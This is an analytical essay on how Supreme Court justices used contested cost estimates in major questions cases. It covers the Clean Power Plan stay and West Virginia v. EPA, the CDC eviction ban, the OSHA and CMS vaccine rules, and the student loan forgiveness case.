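EPA relied on section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act, under which it sets emission standards for existing plants and the states apply them. A standard must reflect the "best system of emission reduction" that EPA, taking cost into account, finds adequately demonstrated. In earlier rules under this section, EPA had assumed that plants would install equipment, such as scrubbers that clean exhaust gas.

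*Modeling EPA's Clean Power Plan* (Hopkins 2015) describes the four "building blocks" that EPA used to calculate the targets in its June 2014 proposal. Coal plants would burn fuel more efficiently, gas plants would run more and coal plants less, companies would add renewable and nuclear power, and customers would use less electricity. The final rule of August 2015 dropped the last of these from the calculation. It aimed to cut power plant emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, and EPA expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38 to 27 percent, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The owner of a coal plant could comply by running it less, building or investing in cleaner plants, or buying credits from someone else.

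That flexibility made the plan cheaper but its cost harder to estimate. A scrubber has a known price, but the cost of moving generation from coal to gas and wind depends on future fuel prices, the cost of new plants, the demand for electricity, and whether states let companies trade credits. It also depends on what would have happened without the rule. If a coal plant would have closed in 2025 anyway because gas was cheap, its closure is not a cost of the rule.

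Forecasters therefore had to model the future with and without the plan and subtract one from the other. *The Economic Impacts of the Clean Power Plan* (2017) compared four such studies, by EPA and the consultancies NERA, Synapse and M.J. Bradley. It concluded that the choice of inputs greatly affected the cost estimates, and that studies with inputs near the middle of expert forecasts were more likely to produce mid-range estimates.

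### The stay of 2016

Twenty-seven states, together with energy companies and trade groups, challenged the plan in the D.C. Circuit and asked for a stay, which would suspend the rule during the case. The D.C. Circuit refused, but the Supreme Court granted the stay on February 9, 2016, by five votes to four. Guillén (2026), in *Leaked memos show Supreme Court ignored climate dangers in Obama regs fight*, notes that the Court had never before blocked a rule that no lower court had yet ruled on. One of the parallel orders, *Dakota v. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2016), lists the four dissenters and contains no reasoning.

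In April 2026 Jodi Kantor and Adam Liptak of the New York Times published 16 pages of memos that the justices had exchanged before the vote. The memos are the only record of the majority's reasons, and they show that Roberts made two separate arguments.

Chief Justice Roberts first argued that the challengers had a fair prospect of winning. Reason's *Leaked Supreme Court Memos Reveal Why Court Stayed Clean Power Plan* (2026) reports that he quoted *Utility Air* on agencies that use an old statute to bring about an "enormous and transformative expansion" of their authority without clear congressional authorization. This was already the major questions argument, and it depended on how new EPA's approach was. He then argued that the challengers would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and he cited the plan's cost as support. According to The New Republic's *Chief Justice John Roberts Sounds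 a Lot Like the Fossil Fuel Lobby* (2026), he called the plan "the most expensive regulation ever imposed on the power sector" and wrote that its net costs might reach $480 billion from 2017 to 2031.

Critics have blurred these two arguments. In May 2026 David Doniger, a Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) lawyer who had worked on the case, wrote about the memos on a Yale Journal on Regulation blog. *New York Times Shadow Docket Papers Show Flimsy Foundations* argues that both Supreme Court decisions rested on a false premise that the plan would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2016 the sum helped to show urgency, but Roberts's view of the law did not depend on it. Doniger also omits the last four words of Roberts's phrase, "on the power sector", which makes Roberts's claim seem bolder than it was. EPA's 1997 air standards, which applied to the whole economy, would probably have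 cost more each year at full compliance than the plan.

The $480 billion was a poor measure of irreparable harm because a stay protects people from losses they would suffer before the courts decide. Here that meant a year or two, and plants did not have to start cutting emissions until 2022. Roberts did have some evidence of short-term harm, since EPA itself had projected that coal production for power plants would fall by 2 percent in 2016 and 2017 and by 4.3 percent in 2018. He also argued that companies would not undo investments once they had made them.

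His best evidence was *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Court had held on June 29, 2015 that a rule on mercury from power plants was unlawful because EPA had not properly considered its cost. A day later an EPA official wrote that most plants were already complying or close to it, and utilities had spent billions of dollars to get there. Justice Alito warned that without a stay the Court's eventual opinion on the Clean Power Plan would be "a mere postscript". Jonathan Adler, the law professor who wrote the Reason article, defends the stay by arguing that firms should not have to make large investments they cannot recover to obey a rule that may be unlawful. His argument does not depend on the plan's exact cost and would apply equally at $20 billion.

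The dissenting justices answered mainly that there was time. Justice Breyer suggested telling the states to return to the Court if EPA refused them a two-year extension for their plans. Justice Kagan said the government seemed to have the better legal arguments, but that the short briefs made it hard to be confident. Only Justice Sotomayor disputed the cost figures, writing that EPA's estimate was "significantly lower" and that the one Roberts had used was "likely biased".

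### Where the $480 billion came from

The estimate comes from *Potential Energy Impacts of the EPA Proposed Clean Power Plan* (Harrison, Smith and colleagues, 2014). NERA Economic Consulting prepared the study for trade and lobbying groups representing coal, mining, oil refining, railways, farming and power companies, among others. It modelled the proposed rule because it came out in October 2014, ten months before EPA issued the final one.

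Harrison and colleagues estimated how much more Americans would spend on energy from 2017 through 2031. They ran two main scenarios and expressed the extra spending as a present value in 2014, using a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation.

In the first scenario, states could use all four of EPA's building blocks to meet their targets. Energy efficiency programmes would cost $560 billion. They would reduce electricity use, which would cut the cost of supplying electricity by $209 billion. Gas for heating and other direct uses would cost $15 billion more. The net cost would be $366 billion.

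In the second scenario, states had to meet the same targets using only the first two building blocks, so renewables, new nuclear power and efficiency did not count. Supplying electricity would cost an extra $335 billion and gas for other uses an extra $144 billion. The total, $479 billion, is Roberts's figure.

The study justified the second scenario by citing doubts about whether EPA could lawfully make states rely on measures beyond the plants themselves. But it kept the targets that EPA had calculated from those same measures. A court that rejected the measures would probably have rejected the targets too, and EPA had asked for comments on alternative targets based on the first two blocks alone. The second scenario therefore describes a rule that nobody had proposed. It is also much harsher than the first scenario. It would close 169 gigawatts of coal capacity instead of 45, and average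 emissions would fall 40 percent below the baseline instead of 22 percent.

The final rule removed the basis for this scenario. It let states count new renewable and nuclear generation and verified efficiency savings, according to congressional testimony by Smith, one of the study's two directors. NERA (2015) published a new analysis of the final rule that November, three months before the stay. States could choose among all the available options in both of its scenarios, but Roberts used the older study.

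The $144 billion for gas arises because power plants would burn more gas and raise its price for everyone else. Much of that money would pass from households and factories to gas producers, so it is largely a transfer rather than a compliance cost.

### The two figures on one scale

Doniger contrasts the $480 billion, a total for fifteen years, with EPA's estimate of $5 billion to $8 billion a year. The first number is 60 to 96 times the second partly because it covers more years. The table puts both on the same basis, using NERA's discount rate and period.

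| Estimate | Version of the plan | Present value, 2017–2031 | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Final rule | $47–75 billion | $5–8 billion |
| NERA, all four measures count | 2014 proposal | $366 billion | $39 billion |
| NERA, only two measures count | 2014 proposal | $479 billion | $51 billion |

The conversion narrows the gap, leaving the higher estimate at six to ten times EPA's. It probably understates the gap, because EPA's figure seems to describe 2030 and costs before then would have been lower.

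The rest of the gap comes mostly from assumptions. Using the first scenario removes $113 billion. The assumed price of energy efficiency explains another large part. EPA put it at 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour saved, at the lowest level of effort, and NERA raised this to 10.6 cents based on an academic review. If states bought the same amount of efficiency at EPA's price, the $560 billion would fall to about $343 billion and the net cost would fall from $366 billion to about $149 billion. This input therefore accounts for more than half of the first scenario's net cost. Other disputed inputs hardly mattered. NERA's clients supplied less optimistic figures for how far coal plants could improve their efficiency, but using EPA's figures changed the first scenario's total by less than 1 percent.

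Both estimates subtract savings on electricity but not the benefits of cleaner air and slower warming. EPA valued those benefits at up to $54 billion a year, according to Doniger. Guillén gives $55 billion to $93 billion, the range EPA published with its 2014 proposal. No justice mentioned the benefits in the memos. Adler told Guillén he was not surprised, because a delay of some months, years before the deadlines, would do little harm to the climate. The rule never took effect, though the justices could not have known that in February 2016.

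Some points favour the larger figure. NERA assumed that every state would find the cheapest way to comply and that companies could foresee future policy, both of which lower the estimate. It also left out the cost of new gas pipelines and power lines, and of wear on coal plants that would have to start and stop more often. Roberts wrote "as high as" and added in a footnote that the industry figures were "likely at the high end of a possible cost range". These points show that $479 billion was possible under harsh conditions, but they do not make it a good estimate of the final rule's cost.

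The sponsors' interest is a reason to check the study, but it does not show which inputs were wrong, and the critics had interests too. NRDC's *New Study, Same Old . . . Tricks* argues that NERA's 2015 analysis used government projections that overstated the cost of renewable power and EPA figures that overstated the cost of energy efficiency.

### A trillion dollars in the background

The stay was still in place when the Trump administration repealed the rule in 2019 and replaced it with a much weaker one. The D.C. Circuit threw out both the repeal and the replacement in 2021, and the Biden administration said it would write a new rule instead of reviving the old one. The Supreme Court took the case anyway and ruled against EPA, six to three.

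In his 2022 opinion for the Supreme Court, Roberts cited EPA's own modelling, which predicted billions of dollars in compliance costs, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. He also cited the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, which had projected that the plan would keep electricity prices 10 percent higher in many states and reduce gross domestic product by at least a trillion 2009 dollars by 2040. Doniger is right that the opinion does not mention the $480 billion, but wrong to say that the only mention of billions is in Justice Gorsuch's concurrence.

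These were better sources than the 2014 industry study. EPA had no reason to exaggerate the cost of its own rule, and EIA had no side in the litigation. But EIA's report dates from May 2015, so it too modelled the proposal, not the final rule. The trillion dollars is a sum of losses over about 25 years. If output averaged $22 trillion a year in 2009 dollars, the economy would produce $550 trillion in that time, and the loss would be less than 0.2 percent of that total. The opinion does not give the share or the period beside the figure.

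Where the figures appear in the opinion matters more than their size. Roberts gave them in the background section and did not return to them when he explained why this was a major questions case. There he relied on the novelty of the power, since EPA had always based these standards on making individual plants run more cleanly. He also noted that section 111(d) was a little-used gap filler, that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes, and that EPA had admitted it lacked some of the expertise needed to manage the electricity grid.

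Roberts did mention price. On EPA's reading, he wrote, the agency would decide how high electricity prices could go before they became "exorbitant". His objection was to EPA making that decision, and it applies whether prices rise by 1 percent or 20. He also noted that EPA could go further next time and force coal plants to stop producing altogether. As in *Utility Air*, the Court considered how much power EPA claimed, but this time nobody had estimated what the widest use of that power would cost.

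### A target met without the plan

Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Breyer and Sotomayor. She argued that a shift to cleaner plants is a "system" in the ordinary sense, and that Congress had already limited EPA by requiring it to weigh cost and the country's energy needs. She said the earlier cases concerned agencies that had strayed far from their usual work and badly disrupted the statutes they administered, and that EPA had done neither by regulating pollution from power plants.

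She also noted that market forces alone had since led the industry to meet the plan's national target, by moving generation from coal to cleaner sources, as the plan would have required. She wrote that this had "proved the Plan's moderation". The industry reached the 2030 target in 2019.

Doniger goes further, concluding that the plan's actual cost was zero and asking how a rule with no economic consequences could pose a major question. He concedes that EPA's estimate was wrong too. All of the forecasts were too high, largely because gas and renewable power became cheaper than forecast. NERA's baseline had gas averaging $5.25 per million British thermal units, but in 2019 it cost about half that.

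An estimate of zero is probably close to the truth for the national total, but some states could have missed their targets even if the country met its own, and companies in those states would have had to pay for credits or new plants. Taxpayers also paid for part of the fall in emissions, because federal tax credits and state mandates supported wind and solar power, but those costs arose without the plan and should not be counted as part of its cost.

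The majority would answer that the doctrine depends on the authority an agency claims, and that a power to decide the country's mix of fuels is large even if its first use is mild. This is consistent with where Roberts placed the figures in the opinion, but it makes the trillion-dollar estimate nearly irrelevant. If the amount matters, the Court should have asked whether the estimate was still credible in 2022; otherwise, the opinion would have been just as strong without it.

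The other answer is that an agency has to know when it acts whether it needs clear authorization, before anyone can see the real cost. A test based on hindsight would have made the plan a major question in 2015 and a minor one in 2019, although the rule and the statute had not changed. A judge in 2016 could therefore reasonably use a forecast. But that does not justify repeating the same forecast six years later without considering what had happened since, particularly when the Court was deciding about a rule that the government did not intend to enforce.

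The choice of forecaster matters most when a threshold falls between the rival estimates. If the threshold had been $100 billion over fifteen years, the plan would have been minor on EPA's figures and major on NERA's, and the case would have become a dispute about the price of energy efficiency. If it had been "billions", EPA and its opponents would have agreed that the plan crossed it. A threshold that low avoids the dispute but also covers many ordinary rules, and by Doniger's measure it would still have misclassified this plan.

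### Gorsuch's private billions

Gorsuch joined Roberts's majority opinion and wrote a concurrence, which Alito joined. Legal Planet's *Whose Major Questions Doctrine?* (2023) contrasts the two opinions. Roberts thought it defied common sense that Congress would delegate so much power in such words, while Gorsuch based the doctrine on the constitutional rule that Congress makes the laws. Gorsuch also tried to define more precisely when the doctrine applies.

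He listed three signs of a major question: the agency claims the power to resolve a matter of great political significance, it intrudes on an area that belongs to state law, or its action is economically large. He wrote that an action is economically large if the agency seeks to regulate a significant portion of the American economy or to require "billions of dollars in spending" by private persons or entities, and he cited *King v. Burwell* for the quoted words.

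In *King*, Roberts described the health insurance tax credits as "involving billions of dollars in spending each year", in a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. The Treasury paid those billions, and private people received them. The passage does not mention private spending. Gorsuch quoted the words "billions of dollars in spending" and himself added that the spending was by private parties.

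Gorsuch's new wording concerns compliance costs, whereas *King* concerned a transfer from the government. The credits in *King* would not meet his test. A cash benefit that cost the Treasury a trillion dollars would not meet it either, unless it counted under another of his signs of a major question. The test does cover ordinary regulation of industry, where firms bear most of the cost.

He also left out "each year", which lowers the threshold. A rule that costs firms $100 million a year, the cutoff for a "major rule" in federal regulatory review, costs them about $2 billion in present value over thirty years at a 3 percent discount rate. On a literal reading, then, dozens of routine rules require billions of dollars in private spending. The threshold would be about twenty times as high if the billions had to recur every year, as they did in *King*.

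Gorsuch could defend the switch on the ground that Congress keeps some control over public spending even when a statute is vague, because the government cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress has no such control over the money that an agency makes private firms spend, which is not in the budget. That is a respectable reason to be more suspicious of compliance costs than of tax credits. *King* also involved some private spending, because the credits made insurance cheap enough that the Act required the four challengers to buy it. But the billions of dollars Roberts cited did not measure that spending, and Gorsuch presented the test as something the Court had already said. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that the Court has repeatedly overstated its earlier holdings instead of giving reasons for expanding the doctrine, and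 Gorsuch's citation of *King* fits that pattern.

When Gorsuch applied his economic test to the Clean Power Plan, he pointed to the size of the electricity industry and to EPA's forecasts of plant closures and lost jobs. He also cited industry analysts who expected consumers' electricity costs to rise by over $200 billion. Their study was for the National Mining Association, which had also been a NERA client in 2014. He did not mention EPA's estimate of $5 billion to $8 billion a year, though that would also have met his test.

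## Evictions and vaccination, 2021 and 2022: a stand-in figure and two opposite results

Between blocking the Clean Power Plan in 2016 and issuing its final decision on it in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled on three emergency measures against COVID-19. In August 2021 it ended a federal ban on evictions. The parties disagreed about what the ban cost landlords, so the majority substituted the amount of rental aid that Congress had appropriated. On January 13, 2022, the Court blocked a rule requiring vaccination or weekly testing for about 84 million workers and allowed a stricter vaccination rule for about 10 million health workers. The agencies estimated that each of the two vaccination rules would cost more than a billion dollars.

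### The eviction ban

In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords from evicting certain tenants who had not paid their rent. Congress extended the ban once, through January 2021, and CDC then extended it three times, to the end of July. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left it in force by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh thought the ban was unlawful, but he cast the fifth vote to keep it because it was about to expire and the remaining weeks would help the states hand out rental aid.

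Congress did not renew the eviction ban. On August 3 the CDC issued a new one, to last until October 3, in counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus. Howe reports in *Court lifts federal ban on evictions* that Justice Breyer noted more than 90 percent of counties had high transmission by then. The Alabama Association of Realtors and other challengers returned to the Court, and on August 26 six justices sided with them.

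The CDC relied on a 1944 statute that lets it make regulations it judges "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states. The statute then lists measures such as inspection, fumigation and the destruction of contaminated animals. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium* (2021) explains that the majority saw these measures as acting directly on the disease, whereas evictions affect its spread only indirectly. The majority called the statute "a wafer-thin reed" for so sweeping a power.

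The majority made its major questions argument second, as a reason to reject CDC's reading even if the text were ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's "Major Questions" Doctrine* (2022) lists the grounds for that argument: the ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, its economic impact was tens of billions of dollars, and it intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs to the states. The majority also cited the 6 million to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction.

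The majority acknowledged that the parties disputed the burden on landlords. It called the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance "a reasonable proxy" for the ban's economic impact.

### What the $50 billion measured

The sum was about $46.5 billion, which Congress appropriated in statutes of December 2020 and March 2021. State and local governments were to pass the money to tenants and landlords. The plaintiffs said it could cover up to 18 months of back and future rent, in a statement quoted in Business Alabama's *Alabama Association of Realtors leads charge to defeat federal eviction moratorium*. The sum therefore measures how much Congress chose to spend on rent during the pandemic. Lam lists it as a cost to industry, although landlords were meant to receive it.

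The aid figure probably overstates what the ban cost. Many tenants fell behind because they had lost their jobs, and they would have owed the same arrears without a ban. Evicting them would not have recovered the missing rent. The ban's cost is the extra loss from keeping a tenant who does not pay instead of finding one who does, which depends on how quickly the landlord could have filled the flat. Tenants also still owed the rent, as Reason (2020) noted when the first ban began, so some of the rent was only delayed. And the aid covered future rent and many months of arrears, whereas the order before the Court was to last two months.

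On the other hand, the aid figure may understate the ban's cost, since Congress may have appropriated less than tenants owed. Housing providers put the cost at about $13 billion a month, according to the trade site RealtyBizNews. Over the thirteen months from September 2020 through September 2021, that would come to $169 billion, more than three times the aid. A rent subsidy also does not compensate owners for losing control of their property, which the majority treated as a serious injury in its own right.

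The $13 billion figure is doubtful. Assuming a typical rent of $1,000 a month, the shortfall would reach $13 billion a month only if 13 million tenants paid nothing. In early August about 3.5 million people told the Census Bureau that they faced eviction within two months, according to PBS's *Supreme Court blocks Biden's temporary eviction ban*. If each were a separate tenant who paid no rent, the shortfall would be $3.5 billion a month. The campaign group Accountable.US (2021) noted that Equity Residential, one of the largest owners of apartments, had collected 97 percent of the rent it expected in the first quarter of 2021. But big companies are a poor guide to landlords with one or two properties, whom the majority had in mind when it wrote that many landlords had modest means.

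By these figures, unpaid rent under the two-month order came to between $7 billion and $26 billion, before subtracting what landlords later recovered. Even the landlords' estimate is little more than half of the proxy. The majority could answer that it was judging the power CDC claimed, and that CDC, having already extended the ban several times, could have kept doing so. Scalia took the same approach to the permit thresholds in *Utility Air*. Under that approach, the cost of a single two-month order is the wrong measure.

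A more basic problem is that the proxy can move in the wrong direction. In 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill with $100 billion in rent relief. Had it become law, landlords would have been better protected, yet the majority's measure of their burden would have doubled. If Congress had appropriated nothing, landlords would have been worse off and the measure would have been zero. An appropriation shows how seriously Congress took unpaid rent, which is some evidence of political significance, but it is little evidence of how much one agency's order added to the problem.

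The error probably did not affect the result. Any plausible estimate was in the billions, and the majority had already found CDC's reading of the text weak and also cited the intrusion on state law. But the Court used the figure again in 2023, when it found that student debt cancellation was ten times as large.

### Breyer's dissent

Breyer, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, did not dispute the $50 billion as a measure but used the same money to support the opposite conclusion. He argued that the landlords had lost only rental income and that the aid reduced that loss, as did the order's requirement that tenants pay as much of their rent as they could. The majority also reasoned that the government had now had time to distribute the aid and so needed the ban less. But KFF Health News' *Eviction Ban Quickly Challenged In Court By Landlords, Real Estate Groups* carried a report from early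 August that only about $3 billion of the $46 billion had reached recipients.

Breyer argued that challengers in an emergency application had to show that CDC's reading was clearly wrong, and that these challengers had not. Lower courts had split, and the D.C. Circuit had supported CDC's reading by citing the statute's grant of power to take measures necessary "in his judgment". Breyer added that the statute plainly allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people's liberty and the states' authority more than a limit on evictions does. That is a good answer to the claim that Congress granted only modest powers, but it is less effective against the majority's objection that CDC's reading had no evident limit, because a quarantine at least separates infected people from others.

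### Two vaccine rules, one day

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court considered a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule required employers with at least 100 employees to make sure that each worker either was vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. OSHA issued it in November 2021 under a power to set emergency standards, without the usual public comment, when workers face "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards.

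*Biden v. Missouri* concerned a rule that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) published the same day as OSHA's. Medicare and Medicaid are the federal health programmes for older and poorer Americans. Hospitals, nursing homes and other providers that took money from the programmes had to have their staff vaccinated, except those with medical or religious exemptions, and could not offer testing instead. A provider that refused could be fined and eventually removed from the programmes.

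Both agencies published cost estimates in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The per-worker amounts below are each estimate divided by the number of workers covered.

| | OSHA rule | CMS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | 84.2 million | About 10 million |
| Agency's cost estimate | About $2.98 billion | About $1.38 billion |
| Period of the estimate | Six months | First year |
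| Cost per worker | About $35 | About $138 |
| Testing instead of vaccination | Yes, if the employer allowed it | No |
| Result in the Supreme Court | Blocked, 6–3 | Allowed, 5–4 |

The CMS rule, which survived, cost about four times as much per worker as OSHA's. Even if OSHA's rule had run for a full year at the same rate, it would have cost about $71 per worker, roughly half the CMS figure. The $71 is an overestimate, because some costs would have arisen only once. However, OSHA's estimate covers only employers' costs, and the rule let employers leave workers to pay for weekly tests.

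OSHA's rule had the higher total cost, so a $2 billion threshold would have matched the outcomes of both cases. Jonas (2023), in *Take the Politics Out of Political Significance*, wrote that the Court had "largely settled" on billions of dollars as the test of economic significance. He cited *King v. Burwell* and, like Gorsuch, described the spending there as private. Both vaccine rules are major under that test if $1 billion is enough, but only OSHA's is if "billions" means at least $2 billion. But a $2 billion threshold would also have covered the air standards in *American Trucking*, which EPA expected to cost several times as much every year even with partial compliance.

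### What the two majorities relied on

No justice in either majority proposed such a line. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the majority found that the rule had vast economic and political significance without citing a dollar figure. It relied on the number of people affected and on the nature of the order, which it called a significant encroachment on the lives and health of employees. In *Biden v. Missouri*, the majority did not discuss whether the question was major, but Judge Matthew Schelp, who had blocked the CMS rule in ten states, had treated its $1.38 billion cost as a sign that it was.

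The number of people affected does not reliably separate the cases either. Ten million health workers is far fewer than the 84 million workers covered by OSHA's rule, but it falls within the range of 6 million to 17 million tenants that the Court had counted against the CDC.

The statutes explain more of the difference between the two results. OSHA may set "occupational" safety standards, and the majority held that COVID-19 is not an occupational hazard in most jobs, because people also catch it at home, at school and at sporting events. It accepted that OSHA could regulate the virus where work creates a special danger, as in a laboratory or a very crowded workplace. The Medicare and Medicaid statutes let the government set conditions for providers that are necessary for patients' health and safety, and on almost any reading that includes keeping nurses from infecting patients.

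The two agencies' past conduct also differed. OSHA had used its emergency power only nine times in fifty years. Courts reviewed six of those standards and upheld only one in full. Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that less than two years earlier OSHA had told a court that the statute did not authorize sweeping health standards. CMS, in contrast, had long required providers to run infection-control programmes, and the majority observed that health workers were used to compulsory vaccination against other diseases.

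This comparison depends on how one describes the practice. Neither agency had ever required a vaccine nationwide. CMS had a precedent only if its rule is described as infection control, and OSHA had one if its rule is described as protection against danger at work, as the three dissenters did when they likened it to fire and sanitation rules. The majority argued against that likeness by quoting a lower court judge's remark that a vaccination "cannot be undone at the end of the workday". A nurse's vaccination cannot be undone either, so the remark cannot explain why the two cases came out differently. The link between the risk and the agency's assigned subject was much stronger for CMS, and that can explain the difference.

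Seven justices voted the same way on both rules. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan voted to allow both, and Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett voted to block both. Thomas argued that CMS had pieced its authority together from scattered provisions and that Congress had not spoken clearly. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Kavanaugh voted to block one and allow the other. Neither wrote separately, so the best evidence of their reasons is the unsigned opinions, which focus on statutory text and agency practice.

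The CMS rule was also a condition on federal money. A hospital could in theory avoid the rule by giving up the payments, whereas an employer could not opt out of OSHA's rule. Few hospitals could afford to do that, but the option makes the power look more like ordinary management of a programme Congress had created, as with the tax credits in *King*.

### Lives saved and gross cost

In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court mentioned dollar costs only after it had settled the question of authority, when it considered whether to block the vaccination rule during the lawsuit. The states and employers said the rule would cost them billions of dollars they could never recover and drive hundreds of thousands of employees from their jobs. The government said it would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent hundreds of thousands of hospital admissions in six months. "It is not our role to weigh such tradeoffs,"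 the majority wrote, because that task belongs to elected officials.

By OSHA's estimates, the rule would have cost employers about $460,000 for each life saved. Federal agencies at the time valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analyses, so the lives saved were worth about $65 billion, more than twenty times the rule's cost. The challengers could dispute OSHA's estimates of both cost and lives saved, and the cost estimate left out much of the disruption they feared from resignations. But that disruption would have had to be enormous to outweigh the benefits.

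When judges cite the cost of a rule in a major questions case, they mean its gross cost. This makes sense because the question is whether the agency has authority to issue the rule. A rule that costs $100 billion and brings benefits worth $100 billion has a net cost of zero, but it is still a major rule. If courts subtracted benefits, an agency could acquire a power that Congress never gave it by showing that it would use the power well.

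But the same reasoning suggests that benefits should add to a rule's significance. A decision that saves 6,500 lives is more important than one that saves none at the same cost. Judges who list only the costs therefore understate the stakes and make the rule look like a pure burden. The majority in *NFIB v. OSHA* avoided this by mentioning the lives saved alongside the billions in costs, but only after deciding that the question was major.

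Courts find it harder to avoid weighing harms when they decide whether to suspend a rule, since the usual test includes harm to each side and to the public. In the eviction case, five months before the vaccination ruling, the majority weighed the landlords' losses against the government's interest in slowing the disease and found that the balance favoured the landlords. It added that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends", which leaves little room for benefits to matter once a court expects the agency to lose on the law.

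## Student loans, 2023: $430 billion and the first comparisons between sums

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six Supreme Court justices held that the Secretary of Education had no power to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Chief Justice Roberts called the plan's economic and political significance "staggering by any measure". For the first time, he also compared the sum at stake with the sum in an earlier major questions case, using the rental aid figure from the eviction case two years before. Justice Barrett wrote a concurrence with an example about a babysitter and a credit card, which three law professors later tested on about 500 Americans.

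### The forgiveness plan

The Higher Education Act of 1965 sets the terms of federal student loans. It lets the Secretary of Education cancel them in a few situations, such as when a borrower dies, becomes permanently disabled or goes bankrupt, or when a school closes before its students finish. In 2003 Congress added the HEROES Act, which lets the Secretary, in a war or national emergency, "waive or modify any statutory or regulatory provision" of the student aid programmes as he thinks necessary to keep affected borrowers from being left worse off on their loans. The House passed it by 421 votes to 1, and the one opponent later said he had meant to vote yes.

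Secretaries used the Act for small adjustments until March 2020, when the Trump administration suspended payments and interest on all federally held student loans. The Biden administration continued the pause, and in August 2022 it announced it would also cancel debt. Borrowers who earned less than $125,000 a year, or $250,000 for a couple, would have up to $10,000 cancelled, or up to $20,000 if they had received a Pell Grant, a federal grant based on financial need. Of 43 million borrowers, 20 million would have owed nothing, and the median debt of the rest would have fallen from $29,400 to $13,600.

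The six states that sued had to show that the plan would injure at least one of them. Missouri had created a corporation that services student loans, and the state estimated that the plan would cost the corporation $44 million a year in fees, about one ten-thousandth of the debt at stake. Roberts counted the corporation's loss as Missouri's, which was enough for the suit to proceed. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the corporation was financially independent of the state and could have sued for itself.

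### Waive, modify or rewrite

Roberts began with the word "modify" and relied on Scalia's 1994 opinion in *MCI*, which defined it as making a moderate change. Earlier uses of the HEROES Act fitted that definition. Secretaries had cut the number of tax forms borrowers had to file, for example, and accepted oral authorizations in place of written ones. The new plan replaced a short list of hardships with an income limit that, by the department's estimate, 98.5 percent of borrowers met. Roberts repeated Scalia's comparison to the French Revolution, which had "modified" the status of the French nobility, and concluded that the plan went beyond modification.

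The government's argument from the word "waive" was better. A Secretary who can strike out a condition can presumably also relax it. Roberts replied that this Secretary had not struck out any specific provision. No section of the Education Act states the borrower's duty to repay, so there was none to waive, as the government conceded. In Roberts's view, the Secretary had deleted the conditions for cancelling a loan and written new ones, with dollar amounts and income limits that Congress had never enacted. The government also cited a clause that tells the Secretary to publish the terms that apply "in lieu of" the old ones. Roberts thought this clause only created a duty to report, and he called it "a wafer-thin reed", repeating the majority's phrase from the eviction case.

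Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought Roberts had read each part of the statute in isolation. She read "waive" and "modify" together as covering everything from a slight adjustment to abolition. She wrote that it would be "insane" to let the Secretary eliminate a requirement or relax it a little but do nothing in between. She also thought the reporting clause made sense only if Congress expected new terms to replace old ones.

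Kagan tested the majority's reading with a hypothetical case in which terrorists set off a dirty bomb in Chicago, millions of residents flee, and the Secretary wants to cancel $10,000 of debt for each affected borrower. She thought Congress had passed the Act for exactly this kind of emergency, yet Roberts's reading would forbid the relief because it too would be a new programme.

Her example also helps to show that Roberts's reading of the statute depends on the kind of change the Secretary made, not on its cost. If a million borrowers fled Chicago, the Secretary would cancel at most $10 billion, a small fraction of the real plan, but Roberts's definition of "modify" would still rule out the cancellation. The pause on payments had cost the government over $100 billion by Kagan's account, yet Roberts declined to say whether it was lawful.

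### Principal and cost

Roberts used two measures of the plan's size. The $430 billion is the face value of the debt that borrowers would no longer owe, and it comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Suspending Student Loan Payments and Canceling Debt* (2022), a letter to two members of Congress. For the cost to taxpayers, Roberts cited *The Biden Student Loan Forgiveness Plan* (Smetters 2022), which gave an estimate of $469 billion to $519 billion from a budget model at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

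| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $430 billion | Congressional Budget Office | Loan principal cancelled |
| About $400 billion | Congressional Budget Office | Present value of the repayments that the government would lose |
| $469 billion | Smetters | Cost of cancelling the loans of people who had left school |
| $519 billion | Smetters | The same, plus current students and those who would enrol by 2031 |

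Principal and cost differ because a dollar of student debt is seldom worth exactly a dollar to the government. Suppose a low-income borrower owes $10,000 and has a repayment plan tied to her income. If she would have repaid only $4,000 in present value before the government forgave the rest, cancelling her loan costs $4,000. Another borrower would have repaid the full $10,000 over ten years at 5 percent interest. If the government discounts those payments at 3 percent, they are worth about $11,000 today, so cancelling the loan costs more than its face value. The Congressional Budget Office expected many borrowers of both kinds. It estimated that the first effect would be slightly stronger, and that the cost would be about 93 cents for each dollar cancelled.

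Smetters published his estimate two days after the announcement and a month before the budget office's letter. His higher figure includes future students, but the plan covered only debt issued by June 30, 2022. His lower figure is closer to the plan, though it leaves out enrolled students who already had loans.

Even the lower figure is $69 billion above the Congressional Budget Office's $400 billion estimate. Part of that gap may come from assumptions about how many people would apply. The office assumed that 90 percent of borrowers with qualifying incomes would do so. If all of them had applied and had owed similar amounts, its estimate would have been about $444 billion. The office called its estimates "highly uncertain", mainly because nobody knew how much borrowers would have repaid without the plan.

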